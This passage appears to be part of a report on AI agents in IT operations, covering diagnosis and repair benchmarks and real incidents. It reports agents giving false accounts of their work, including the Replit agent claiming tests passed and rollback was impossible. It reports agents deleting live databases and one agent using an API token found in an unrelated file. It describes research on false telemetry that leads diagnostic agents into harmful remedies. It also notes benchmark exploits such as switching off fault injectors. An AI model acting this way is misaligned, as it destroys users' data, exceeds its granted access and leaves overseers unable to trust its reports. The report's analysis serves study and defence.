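| Original, technical | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Naive, sure of the cause | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Novice, no cause given | 0.675 | 31% | 11% |
| Novice, but in a confident tone | 0.714 | 28% | 13% |
| Naive, but unsure of the cause | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| Naive, unsure and without addresses or names | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |

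The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to 14.5 percentage points from wording alone, is the gap between the original and novice versions. The version in the last row did worse, scoring 32.3 points below the original. A confident but mistaken accusation from the user did not lower the average score, even though language models tend to defer to what users assert. Tseng and colleagues explain that an agent can test and refute a definite claim but not a vague one.

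This explanation is plausible, but the paper's conclusion that checkable detail matters and confidence does not is too strong. The unsure naive tickets contain as many addresses and names as the confident ones, yet the mean score on them is 18.2 points lower. Removing the addresses and names lowered the score by a further 14.1 points. Much of the first drop comes from a single agent. Claude Code fell from 0.911 to 0.486 when the reporter was unsure, whereas SADE fell only from 0.773 to 0.698. On tickets without any addresses or names, Claude Code gave no answer in 49% of runs, and 74% of the answers it did give were false diagnoses. It correctly found the network healthy in only about one run in eight.

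Claude Code also made more tool calls when complaints were vague. It averaged 30 before answering tickets without details, compared with 13 for accurate reports of real faults. Runs that ended without an answer made up 9% of the 3,960 runs but 23% of the $1,525 spent. A help desk could ask users for an address, a device and a time before starting an agent, although FaulT-Bench did not test whether this helps.

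These results come from two models that have since been superseded, tested with a single turn limit and judged by a language model. Scores also varied by at least 0.5 between runs for 8% of the combinations of agent and scenario. The broad contrast between results on real faults and on healthy networks is more reliable than small differences between agents.

### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

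An agent can also name the right cause without establishing it. In the slow checkout example, an agent might blame the payment service only because it was updated that morning. The diagnosis would be correct, but the agent would not have found that payments were waiting for database connections. The same reasoning would produce a false diagnosis on a day when the morning's update was harmless. A test that scores only the final answer gives this guess the same credit as a proper investigation.

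To detect such guesses, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole path from cause to symptom in 500 test cases. Because the faults had been injected deliberately, the researchers knew the true causes and could trace each fault's effects forward to the symptom instead of guessing backwards from it. Across 11 leading models, agents named at least one service that was truly at fault in 76.0% of cases, but they also connected that service to the symptom by a path the researchers had verified in only 61.5%. Roughly one in five of the answers that named a faulty service therefore lacked the reasoning needed to support it.

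Agents in OpenRCA 2.0 identified the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases, averaged over 11 models. BiAn scored 95.5%, but it only had to rank six preselected devices, whereas the OpenRCA 2.0 agents had to find every cause and name nothing else. The best models did better than the 20.7% average, but that average is still a poor basis for letting an agent handle incidents alone, because repairing only one of two causes may leave the service down.

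Coding agents have a similar problem. *DataTrace* (November 2026), a paper on tracing errors in data, cites AgentLens, a study of runs in which coding agents passed their tests. In 0.5% to 23.2% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent reached a correct repair by chaotic steps or without verifying it. The models ranked differently by pass rate than by the quality of their work.

Researchers have also begun to catalogue the errors in agents' reasoning. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) evaluates six open-source models on 48,000 simulated failures, both as agents and without tools. It identifies 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predict whether the final diagnosis will be right. It also criticises tests that measure how closely an agent's wording resembles a reference answer, since a partly wrong diagnosis can use most of the right words.

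If some reasoning failures predict wrong answers, a reviewer could check for them before acting on a diagnosis. This is easier when the agent works in separate steps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the diagnosis from that point.

### False accounts of an agent's own work

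Agents also make false statements about what they have done. A well-known example comes from July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to The Stack, the agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Like many operations agents, this coding agent could change a live database and reported on its own work.

The agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin later described the software as a demonstration app, although the deleted data were real.

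After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on July 20 that a backup existed and that one click could restore the whole project. Masad also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Missing documents may explain why the agent did not know about the rollback feature, but not why it described the loss as certain instead of saying that it did not know.

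Lemkin's other complaints are harder to attribute to missing documents. On July 17, the day before reporting the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. In a thread quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin added that the agent had falsely claimed that unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) had passed, which Lemkin discovered only when another part of the software failed. Masad's statements confirm the deletion and the missing documents, but the evidence for these other complaints is Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts.

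The agent also said it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". Many reports repeated this as a confession. The agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done the most lasting harm of all its false statements. SaaStr says that it nearly prevented the recovery, and an engineer who believes that the data are gone may stop looking for a backup or overwrite it. Engineers can avoid this by checking the list of backups, the output of the test program, and a command log that the agent cannot edit, rather than relying on the agent's account. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and giving the agent access to the missing documents. The problem continued after the models of 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its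 agents had denied making a change that it had made.

### Evidence that outsiders can influence

Some of the evidence an agent reads was written by people outside the company. Logs record what users send to a service, including names and search terms they chose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a July paper on agents that investigate break-ins, therefore treats logs as untrusted input. Even an accurate log preserves whatever an outsider wrote, and a language model may take that text as a fact about the system or even as an instruction. Tickets are more exposed than logs because the person who opens one writes all of it. Evidence can also mislead an agent without an attacker, as in an incident at Amazon that involved an outdated wiki.

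*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measured how easily false telemetry can mislead an agent. The three test applications, a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, were all running without faults, as in FaulT-Bench's false complaints. The simulated attacker had no special access and did not know how the agent worked, but could cause text to appear in the telemetry. That text gave a plausible but false cause for an alarm and a remedy that would make the system less secure, such as returning a program to a version with known security holes.

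The researchers tested each combination of the three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's remedy. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models are old, and the gap between them suggests that newer models may resist better, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A harmful recommendation counted as a success even if nobody had applied it, so the trials measured something narrower than agents compromising their own systems, which is how *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the result.

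The form of the false text strongly affected whether the agent accepted it. The researchers tested ten standard prompt injections, which try to override the agent's instructions with new ones, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and ignored it in 42.9%. It accepted false text far more often when the text looked like a finding about the cause of the fault, which was what the agent had been asked to find.

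The agents sometimes made the false cause more convincing. In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version, which was not in the attacker's text. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest of the diagnosis. Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard when the approver sees only the agent's report and not the log lines behind it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. Detectors that scan text for prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta, consistently failed to catch the false findings. The other defence, which they call AIOpsShield, replaces text that outsiders could have written with neutral labels before the agent sees it, without trying to judge whether the text is malicious. A user's name might become "User#12", for example. Defenders work out which parts of the telemetry can contain such text before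 the agent goes into use. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can notice that one user keeps appearing. Engineers can still read the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. They report that the agents did their normal work about as well as before, because diagnosing a fault seldom requires outsiders' text. The result is encouraging, but the repeated attacks were not designed to defeat the defence. The defence could fail if defenders overlook a place where outsiders' text appears, or if a log lacks the regular structure that software needs to separate out that text. It does not protect against an attacker who has tampered with the agent's tools.

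Bilal and colleagues also list compromised operational evidence as a threat to operations agents. If a compromised device logs events that never happened, comparing its logs with metrics and traces could expose it. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues studied, the errors behind the alarm were real and only their explanation was false. The comparison would help less there, because the metrics would show the same errors as the logs.

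AIOpsShield's approach is hard to apply to tickets. Software can remove a user's name from a log line and leave a useful record of the error. In the gateway ticket, the users' words are the only account of the problem, so removing everything outsiders wrote would leave the agent with nothing to investigate.

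## From diagnosis to repair: what live tests show

After an agent finds the cause of a fault, it still has to choose an action, carry it out and confirm that users can work again. Tests on stored telemetry cannot measure whether an agent restores service, because they give it no running system to repair. FaulT-Bench used running networks but scored only the diagnosis. Researchers therefore also run live tests, in which they deliberately break a running application that an agent looks after.

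### How a live test works

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which came out in May, is a live test with 90 problems. For each one, software starts an application made of microservices, such as a social network or a hotel booking site, and sends it simulated user requests. The software then introduces a fault, such as giving a service the wrong network port so that requests to it fail.

The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and it can run kubectl, the command-line tool for inspecting and changing whatever Kubernetes manages. On average, the agents in the study ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything.

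Each agent submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether the agent named the component where the fault began or only one that was affected by it. A diagnosis needs seven of the nine points to pass. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. When the agent declares its repair finished, ordinary software tests whether the fault is gone and users' requests succeed.

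Two earlier tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench (both 2025), show why the check on the repair matters. They also gave agents a running system with a fault in it. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that restarted everything could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the restart cleared the alert and left the defect in place. In both tests, an agent could also find the program injecting the fault and switch it off. A restart is a legitimate mitigation if the service then stays healthy, but checking only the alert does not show whether it will. SREGym hides the fault injection from the agent and checks the state of the system instead.

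### Results on SREGym

Clark and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Stratus, a research agent for operations work, which can undo a failed repair and try again. Each agent had three 30-minute attempts at every problem. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once on an otherwise quiet system and once with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. In each table cell, the first figure is for the quiet system and the second is for the system with noise.

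| Agent | Right diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnoses. The researchers conclude that noise affects mitigation less, which is true in three of the four rows. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17 percentage points, and the researchers note that it often ran out of time under noise.

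Noise seems to hurt because, as the agents' records show, all of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause and to interpret later evidence as support for it. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the shop's tracing software, and neither inspected the front end in any run. In another problem, the database had the wrong password. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed a memory shortage. These errors resemble the false diagnoses that agents made on healthy networks.

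The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that the older tests lacked. On a system without noise, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in only 28.2% of runs on the new kinds. Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%, and Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 17.9%. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because each figure for the new kinds comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code did better on the new kinds with noise (48.7%) than without, probably by chance.

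One of the new problems simulates a failing disk. The database on the affected machine crashes with an input/output error because it cannot read its files. In nine runs on the quiet system, three for each agent, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, too much traffic, or an application that handled errors badly. None suggested looking at the disk, although checking the machine's error log and the disk's health report is a standard response to such an error.

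Metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance starts a breakdown that keeps itself going, were also hard for the agents. In one example, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retries up to 30 times. It works until a short burst of processor load delays replies. Each late reply then causes more requests, which delay the next replies further, so the overload continues after the burst ends. Clark and colleagues built these problems from two conditions, a bad setting and a system with little spare capacity. The agents usually found the bad setting, but none explained how the two conditions worked together. Some still restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the programs, which cleared the backlog of retries.

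Agents often repaired problems they had misdiagnosed in the rest of the test too. Mitigation succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs after a right diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and the noise. This difference probably overstates how much a right diagnosis helps, since a problem that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. The table implies that between 16% and 32% of the successful repairs on the quiet system followed a wrong diagnosis. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, which is reasonable as long as the failed attempts do no harm.

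A team that lets an agent make repairs can't treat recovery as proof that the agent's diagnosis was correct. If the team records a wrong diagnosis in the postmortem because the service recovered, the defect may remain and cause another incident.

### Sixty overlapping faults

SREGym gives an agent one incident and tells it that something is wrong. SRE-Marathon, which Tian and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to a bad on-call shift. It introduces about 60 faults into a live application over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, then runs for another 30 minutes without new ones. About six faults are active at once on average, and ten or eleven at the peak. Some arrive as plausible code changes that have passed the service's automatic tests. The agent is not told when a fault begins and sees only the alerts, which may come from several faults at once.

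The test starts the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds, but the agent's notes carry over to the next turn. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. A repair counts only if the symptom disappears before then and does not return, so a restart that helps for only a minute does not count.

For each fault $f$ in the set of injected faults $\mathcal{F}$, the researchers record whether the agent correlated it ($a_f = 1$), which means linking at least one of its alerts to the right incident. They also record whether the agent located it ($b_f = 1$), by naming both the faulty service and the code or setting responsible, and whether it repaired it ($c_f = 1$). Each of these is 0 otherwise. The Marathon-Score is

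$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3},$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation during the run and 0 if it did not. The products enforce an order, so an agent earns nothing for locating a fault that it did not correlate.

Suppose a run has 60 faults. The agent correlates 42 of them, also locates 24 of those, and also repairs one of those 24. Its score is

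$$100\cdot\frac{42+24+1}{3\cdot 60}=37.2.$$

One attempt at a forbidden action would halve this score to 18.6, even if the system blocked it. An agent that correlated all 60 faults and did nothing else would score 33.3, so an agent can get a respectable score without repairing anything.

The researchers compared ten methods, nine of which they ran on both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, the rule-based runbook, uses a fixed table to decide whether to roll back, restart or add capacity in response to each alert. The table below gives selected results, averaged over three runs, one on each of three applications. The last column shows the disruption to users as a percentage of the disruption when nobody intervened, so a figure above 100% means that users were worse off.

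| Method | Model | Marathon-Score | Faults repaired | Disruption compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 1.7% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 0% | 92.8% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 150.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | Kimi K2.5 | 19.8 | 0% | 124.3% |
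| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 80.7% |

The runbook repaired more faults than any other method, but only 2.4% of them. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, three times in six runs. It also had the highest score, even though it groups alerts by fixed rules and makes only one model call per turn for diagnoses and repairs. RAG uses the same prompt and gathers telemetry the same way but leaves the grouping to the model, and it scored 18 points lower on Kimi K2.5 and 23 points lower on GPT-5.6 Luna. When alerts from many faults arrive together, ordinary software may sort them better than a model.

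Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, counting the runbook as one, left users worse off than taking no action. But chance affects these figures considerably. ORBIT never carried out a repair, yet measured disruption was 7% lower than in the no-action run. OpsMem on Kimi K2.5 took only five actions in three runs, and disruption was 24% higher than with no action. RAG had the worst result, and nearly half of its 68 actions hit services with no active fault. Keep-agent, on the same model, hit such services with almost the same share of its 69 actions, yet disruption fell below the no-action level. The researchers compared every run with a single recording of the system left alone, so they can't say how much two such recordings would differ. An agent's repairs can clearly do harm, but this test measures the amount only roughly.

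No agent attempted any of the forbidden operations, which were reading protected secrets, deleting the test's own part of the system and editing the test's rules. This is weak evidence of restraint, because none of the 19 available tools was designed for those operations. Agents did use permitted tools to change services that the fault could not have affected. Such changes made up 35% of the ReAct agent's actions when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 22% on Kimi K2.5, but Keep-agent made none on GPT-5.6 Luna.

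### Why the two tests give such different results

An agent can repair three-quarters of the faults on one test and almost none on another even if the faults are equally hard. Tian and colleagues also ran the ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules. It repaired 50% of the faults when a run had five, 18% when it had ten and 0.6% when it had about sixty. Its success at grouping alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The heavier load probably explains part of the decline, but the short runs also left every fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time for each.

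Lack of time alone could explain many of the missed repairs. On SREGym, repairs on the quiet system took Codex about 6 minutes on average and Claude Code about 12. In SRE-Marathon, some faults disappear after four minutes, and an agent may lose two of those minutes before its next turn. Two runs had the same kind of fault, a release that pointed to a bad version of a program. In one, Keep-agent rolled the release back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two settings that made no difference and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It got to the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

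Wrong remedies were a problem as well as slow ones. The ReAct agent running on Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on services with an active fault that it never repaired. Under pressure, it also filed more incident reports instead of taking more actions, going from about 4 reports per turn to more than 35.

The budgets differ too. Tian and colleagues kept each run below $8. Claude Code used about 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on a single SREGym problem, but only 6.7 million for a whole marathon run on Kimi K2.5, or roughly 100,000 per fault. Cost limits like the $8 cap are realistic for teams with thousands of alerts. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that Datadog, a monitoring company, trained its own model for investigating incidents, Scout 1.0, to make each investigation cheaper, so that customers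 can run more of them and start earlier.

The choice of models explains less of the gap between the SREGym and SRE-Marathon results than it may appear to. The researchers chose SRE-Marathon's two models for their price, and neither is among the most capable. But one of them, Kimi K2.5, was used in both tests. With Stratus, it repaired about 40% of SREGym's problems, but no method using it repaired more than 2.3% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. Stronger models may well do better under load, though they would still have to work within the two-minute turns.

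Neither test predicts how well an agent would do on a real service. SRE-Marathon's schedule is deliberately heavier than a typical hour of operations, and real faults rarely remove themselves after ten minutes. The results also depend on which faults occur. On one application, the ReAct agent's scores ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three schedules, so Keep-agent's eight-point lead over the runbook might not hold on another schedule. SREGym is easier than real operations partly because its largest application has only about 40 services. A large internet company may run thousands, so an agent there would have many more places to look.

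### Scores since May 2026

Newer agents have already beaten SREGym's original results. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work for Cognition, report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that the company's new operations agent achieved 100% end-to-end success in October, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right every time. Their chart is labelled SREGym-Lite, a reduced version of the test, so the result may not extend to all 90 problems or to the disk faults that the agents could not handle in May.

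Faults in the reduced version, SREGym-Lite, may also be easier to diagnose. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline without a language model agent. Ordinary software collects evidence from the system and lists possible causes, and a component called Jev picks one. On 21 SREGym-Lite faults, the pipeline passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. That is a higher rate than any agent reached on the full test in May, but the pipeline made no repairs, and choosing from a prepared list is easier than forming a hypothesis about an unlisted fault.

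Cognition also says that Devin Oncall handled half of the incidents at one customer, the investment platform AngelList, "end-to-end on its own". If that is accurate, it is one of the few published success figures for repairs on a live service. Rachleff and colleagues do not say how many incidents the figure covers or what counted as handling one.

Scores for diagnosis remain much lower on ITBench-AA, a stricter successor to ITBench that asks only for the cause and deducts points when an agent names anything beyond the true one. The leaderboard that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in May put Claude Opus 4.7 first with 47%. GPT-5.5 scored about 46% in an average of 31 turns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30% in 83 turns, so longer investigations did not produce better answers. According to the test's Hugging Face page, an agent also loses points if it names the software that injected the fault,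 even though that software did in a sense cause it.

### Agents that store repair procedures

Most agents in these tests begin each incident with no memory of earlier ones, even if they repaired the same fault the day before. Human teams keep playbooks to avoid this problem. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's experience that a good playbook cuts engineers' repair time to about a third. The paper introduces SDO, an agent that writes its own playbooks.

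After each successful repair, SDO saves a playbook for the fault, with placeholders instead of service names. It also saves a detector, a small program that watches for the same condition without calling a language model. Suppose a program fails because Kubernetes can't find its settings file. The next time any program refers to a missing settings file, the detector reports the program and the file, and suggests the matching playbook. The agent checks that the file is missing before it applies the repair. If the playbook doesn't fit, the agent investigates from the beginning.

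Li and colleagues tested SDO on a variant of SREGym with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They let it store procedures from 50 incidents, froze its memory, and gave it 30 new incidents whose causes it had already encountered in other forms. SDO's median time to resolution was 282 seconds, compared with 584 for the same model without memory. Accuracy did not improve. SDO got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 18 of the 30 incidents, and the agent without memory did so in 19.

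In nine of 30 incidents with unfamiliar causes, the detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks, which the agent looked at and set aside. Both versions solved 17 of the 30. This is a better result than SADE's in FaulT-Bench, where SADE's playbooks seem to have increased its false diagnoses. But every incident in SDO's test contained a real fault, so the test can't show whether stored playbooks would lead SDO to "repair" a healthy system.

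How an agent stored its experience made a large difference to its success. In a separate series of 200 incidents, another version of the agent had the raw records of its earlier work and could choose which to read. Its rate of complete success was 31.8%, compared with 62.7% for the agent with no memory and 65.4% for SDO. The records grew with every incident, and once an old case looked relevant, the agent kept pursuing that case's cause even when the evidence suggested a different one. Amazon's triage agent could make the same mistake with its archive of closed tickets, although it stores them in condensed form.

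SDO also needs a reliable test of when its work is finished. A separate agent, the health judge, produces the programs that check whether an application is healthy, using a person's description of what the application should do, so the agent that makes repairs can't redefine success. Li and colleagues tested this separation on a related task, setting up 11 applications from their source code. Without the judge, the agent declared success all 11 times, but only four of the applications worked when outside software sent them requests. With the judge, all 11 worked, though the average setup took 107 minutes instead of 46 and used more than three times as many tokens.

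## Outages and data loss after agents acted or gave advice

Agents have damaged systems that real customers relied on, whereas wrong repairs in the live tests disrupted only simulated users. In the best-known cases, from December 2025 to April 2026, an agent deleted or reportedly deleted live infrastructure. In another case, at Amazon's online store, an engineer followed an agent's bad advice. Companies sell most of these agents for writing code, but the agents were doing operations work when they changed live cloud systems.

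### A course platform deleted through Terraform

Alexey Grigorev, who founded the free course provider DataTalks.Club, gave the fullest account, describing his own data loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) on his newsletter alexeyondata. On the evening of February 26, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from text files and records everything it has built in a state file. `terraform plan` compares the text files with that record and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the record. The damage from a destroy command therefore depends on which state file is in the folder when it runs.

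Grigorev had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it could change the live platform without asking.

Grigorev had a new laptop, but Terraform's state file, which records the resources that already exist, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build about a hundred resources where he expected five or six, and the agent had started building them before he stopped it. He told it to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked the copy into the folder it was using. The state file there now listed the live course platform. When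 the agent failed to remove some duplicates one by one, it proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev, who had not noticed that the state file had changed, let the command run.

It deleted the database, the private network and the servers' load balancers. Two and a half years of students' homework and projects were lost, including a table with 1,943,200 rows. The nightly backups also disappeared, because AWS removes a managed database's automatic backups when someone deletes the database this way. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a copy of the data that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

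Nobody disputes these events, although the evidence is Grigorev's word alone and his two accounts differ on a detail. In the newsletter, the agent announced the destroy command and he did not stop it, while in the interview, the agent suggested it and he agreed. Grigorev wrote that the incident "was my fault", but he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what it does.

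### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

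Nobody had given the agent an API token for this purpose, but it found one in a file unrelated to its task. An API token is a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the token covered the whole account, though Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

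The deletion took a single request and, by Crane's account, nine seconds. Someone who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's API, which at the time deleted volumes immediately, without confirmation.

The backups were lost along with the database. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. Car rental firms lost recent reservations and new customer accounts, and some could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

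PocketOS began to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data from separate copies it keeps off site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The same recovery may not be possible for a customer who loses data in a slightly different way. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data inside a database asked for the same help. Railway replied that the two cases were very different, because its safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume.

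Crane blamed Cursor and, more severely, Railway. Critics on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, to which Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The reply fairly describes what happened but is a weak defence, since an agent that can read a file can use any key stored in it. Crane's complaint about the backups is also only partly fair. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though Crane says the warning was buried. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*).

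PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project settings, and Crane says that both these rules and Cursor's own safeguards failed. If the safeguards were only written instructions, none of them could have blocked the agent's actions. The agent's apology listed the rules it had broken, but like the apology in the Replit case, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

### Two reported cases at Amazon Web Services

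Much less is known about two cases that the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Four people told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, the company's coding assistant, to make changes to a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

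The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. No public account explains how engineers restored the service or why it took 13 hours. Deleting and recreating a disposable environment is an ordinary way to get a clean start, and the agent may have mistakenly treated this environment as disposable.

Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" in a public rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. It said the event had not affected computing, storage or databases and that no customer had inquired about it. In other statements, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon called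 the interruption "brief" but did not give its length, say what Kiro had done, or deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The second reported case involves Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Several employees confirmed it to the Financial Times. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". As in the Kiro case, the engineers reportedly did not need a second approval. The public does not know which system failed, what the agent did, how long the failure lasted or how it ended.

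Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true even if an incident did occur, provided the agent broke only an internal system. But the Amazon Q case is an allegation with few details and a flat denial from the company, so it is a poor basis for lessons.

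### Bad advice at Amazon's online store

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026. The worst, on March 5, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon says that in one of the four, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has not said what the engineer was trying to do or which system the engineer changed.

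Unlike in the deletions, the agent did not need write access to cause harm, because the engineer had it and made the change. Most of the deployed agents described earlier are read-only, but that restriction would not have prevented this incident. Checking the engineer's change or the age of the page behind the advice might have prevented it.

CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents prepared for a meeting about the outages. Fortune (2026) quotes some of the documents' wording. The table compares the documents with the correction Amazon published on its website.

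| | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | A "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter | A few outages within about a week |
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor among several | One incident involved an AI tool |
| Code written by AI | Not mentioned in the reported wording | None |
| Why it happened | "Best practices and safeguards" for generative AI not yet fully established | A user error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far |

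Amazon's denial is largely compatible with the internal documents' main claim. A change can be AI-assisted without containing any code that a model wrote, for example when an engineer edits a setting on an agent's advice. A pattern over several months could also exist even if AI played a part in only one incident in a particular week. The denial does refute a stronger claim that spread after the first reports, that AI-written code had brought down the shop.

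Somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, but neither shows why the reference was removed. The author may have found that it was wrong, or someone may have found it embarrassing.

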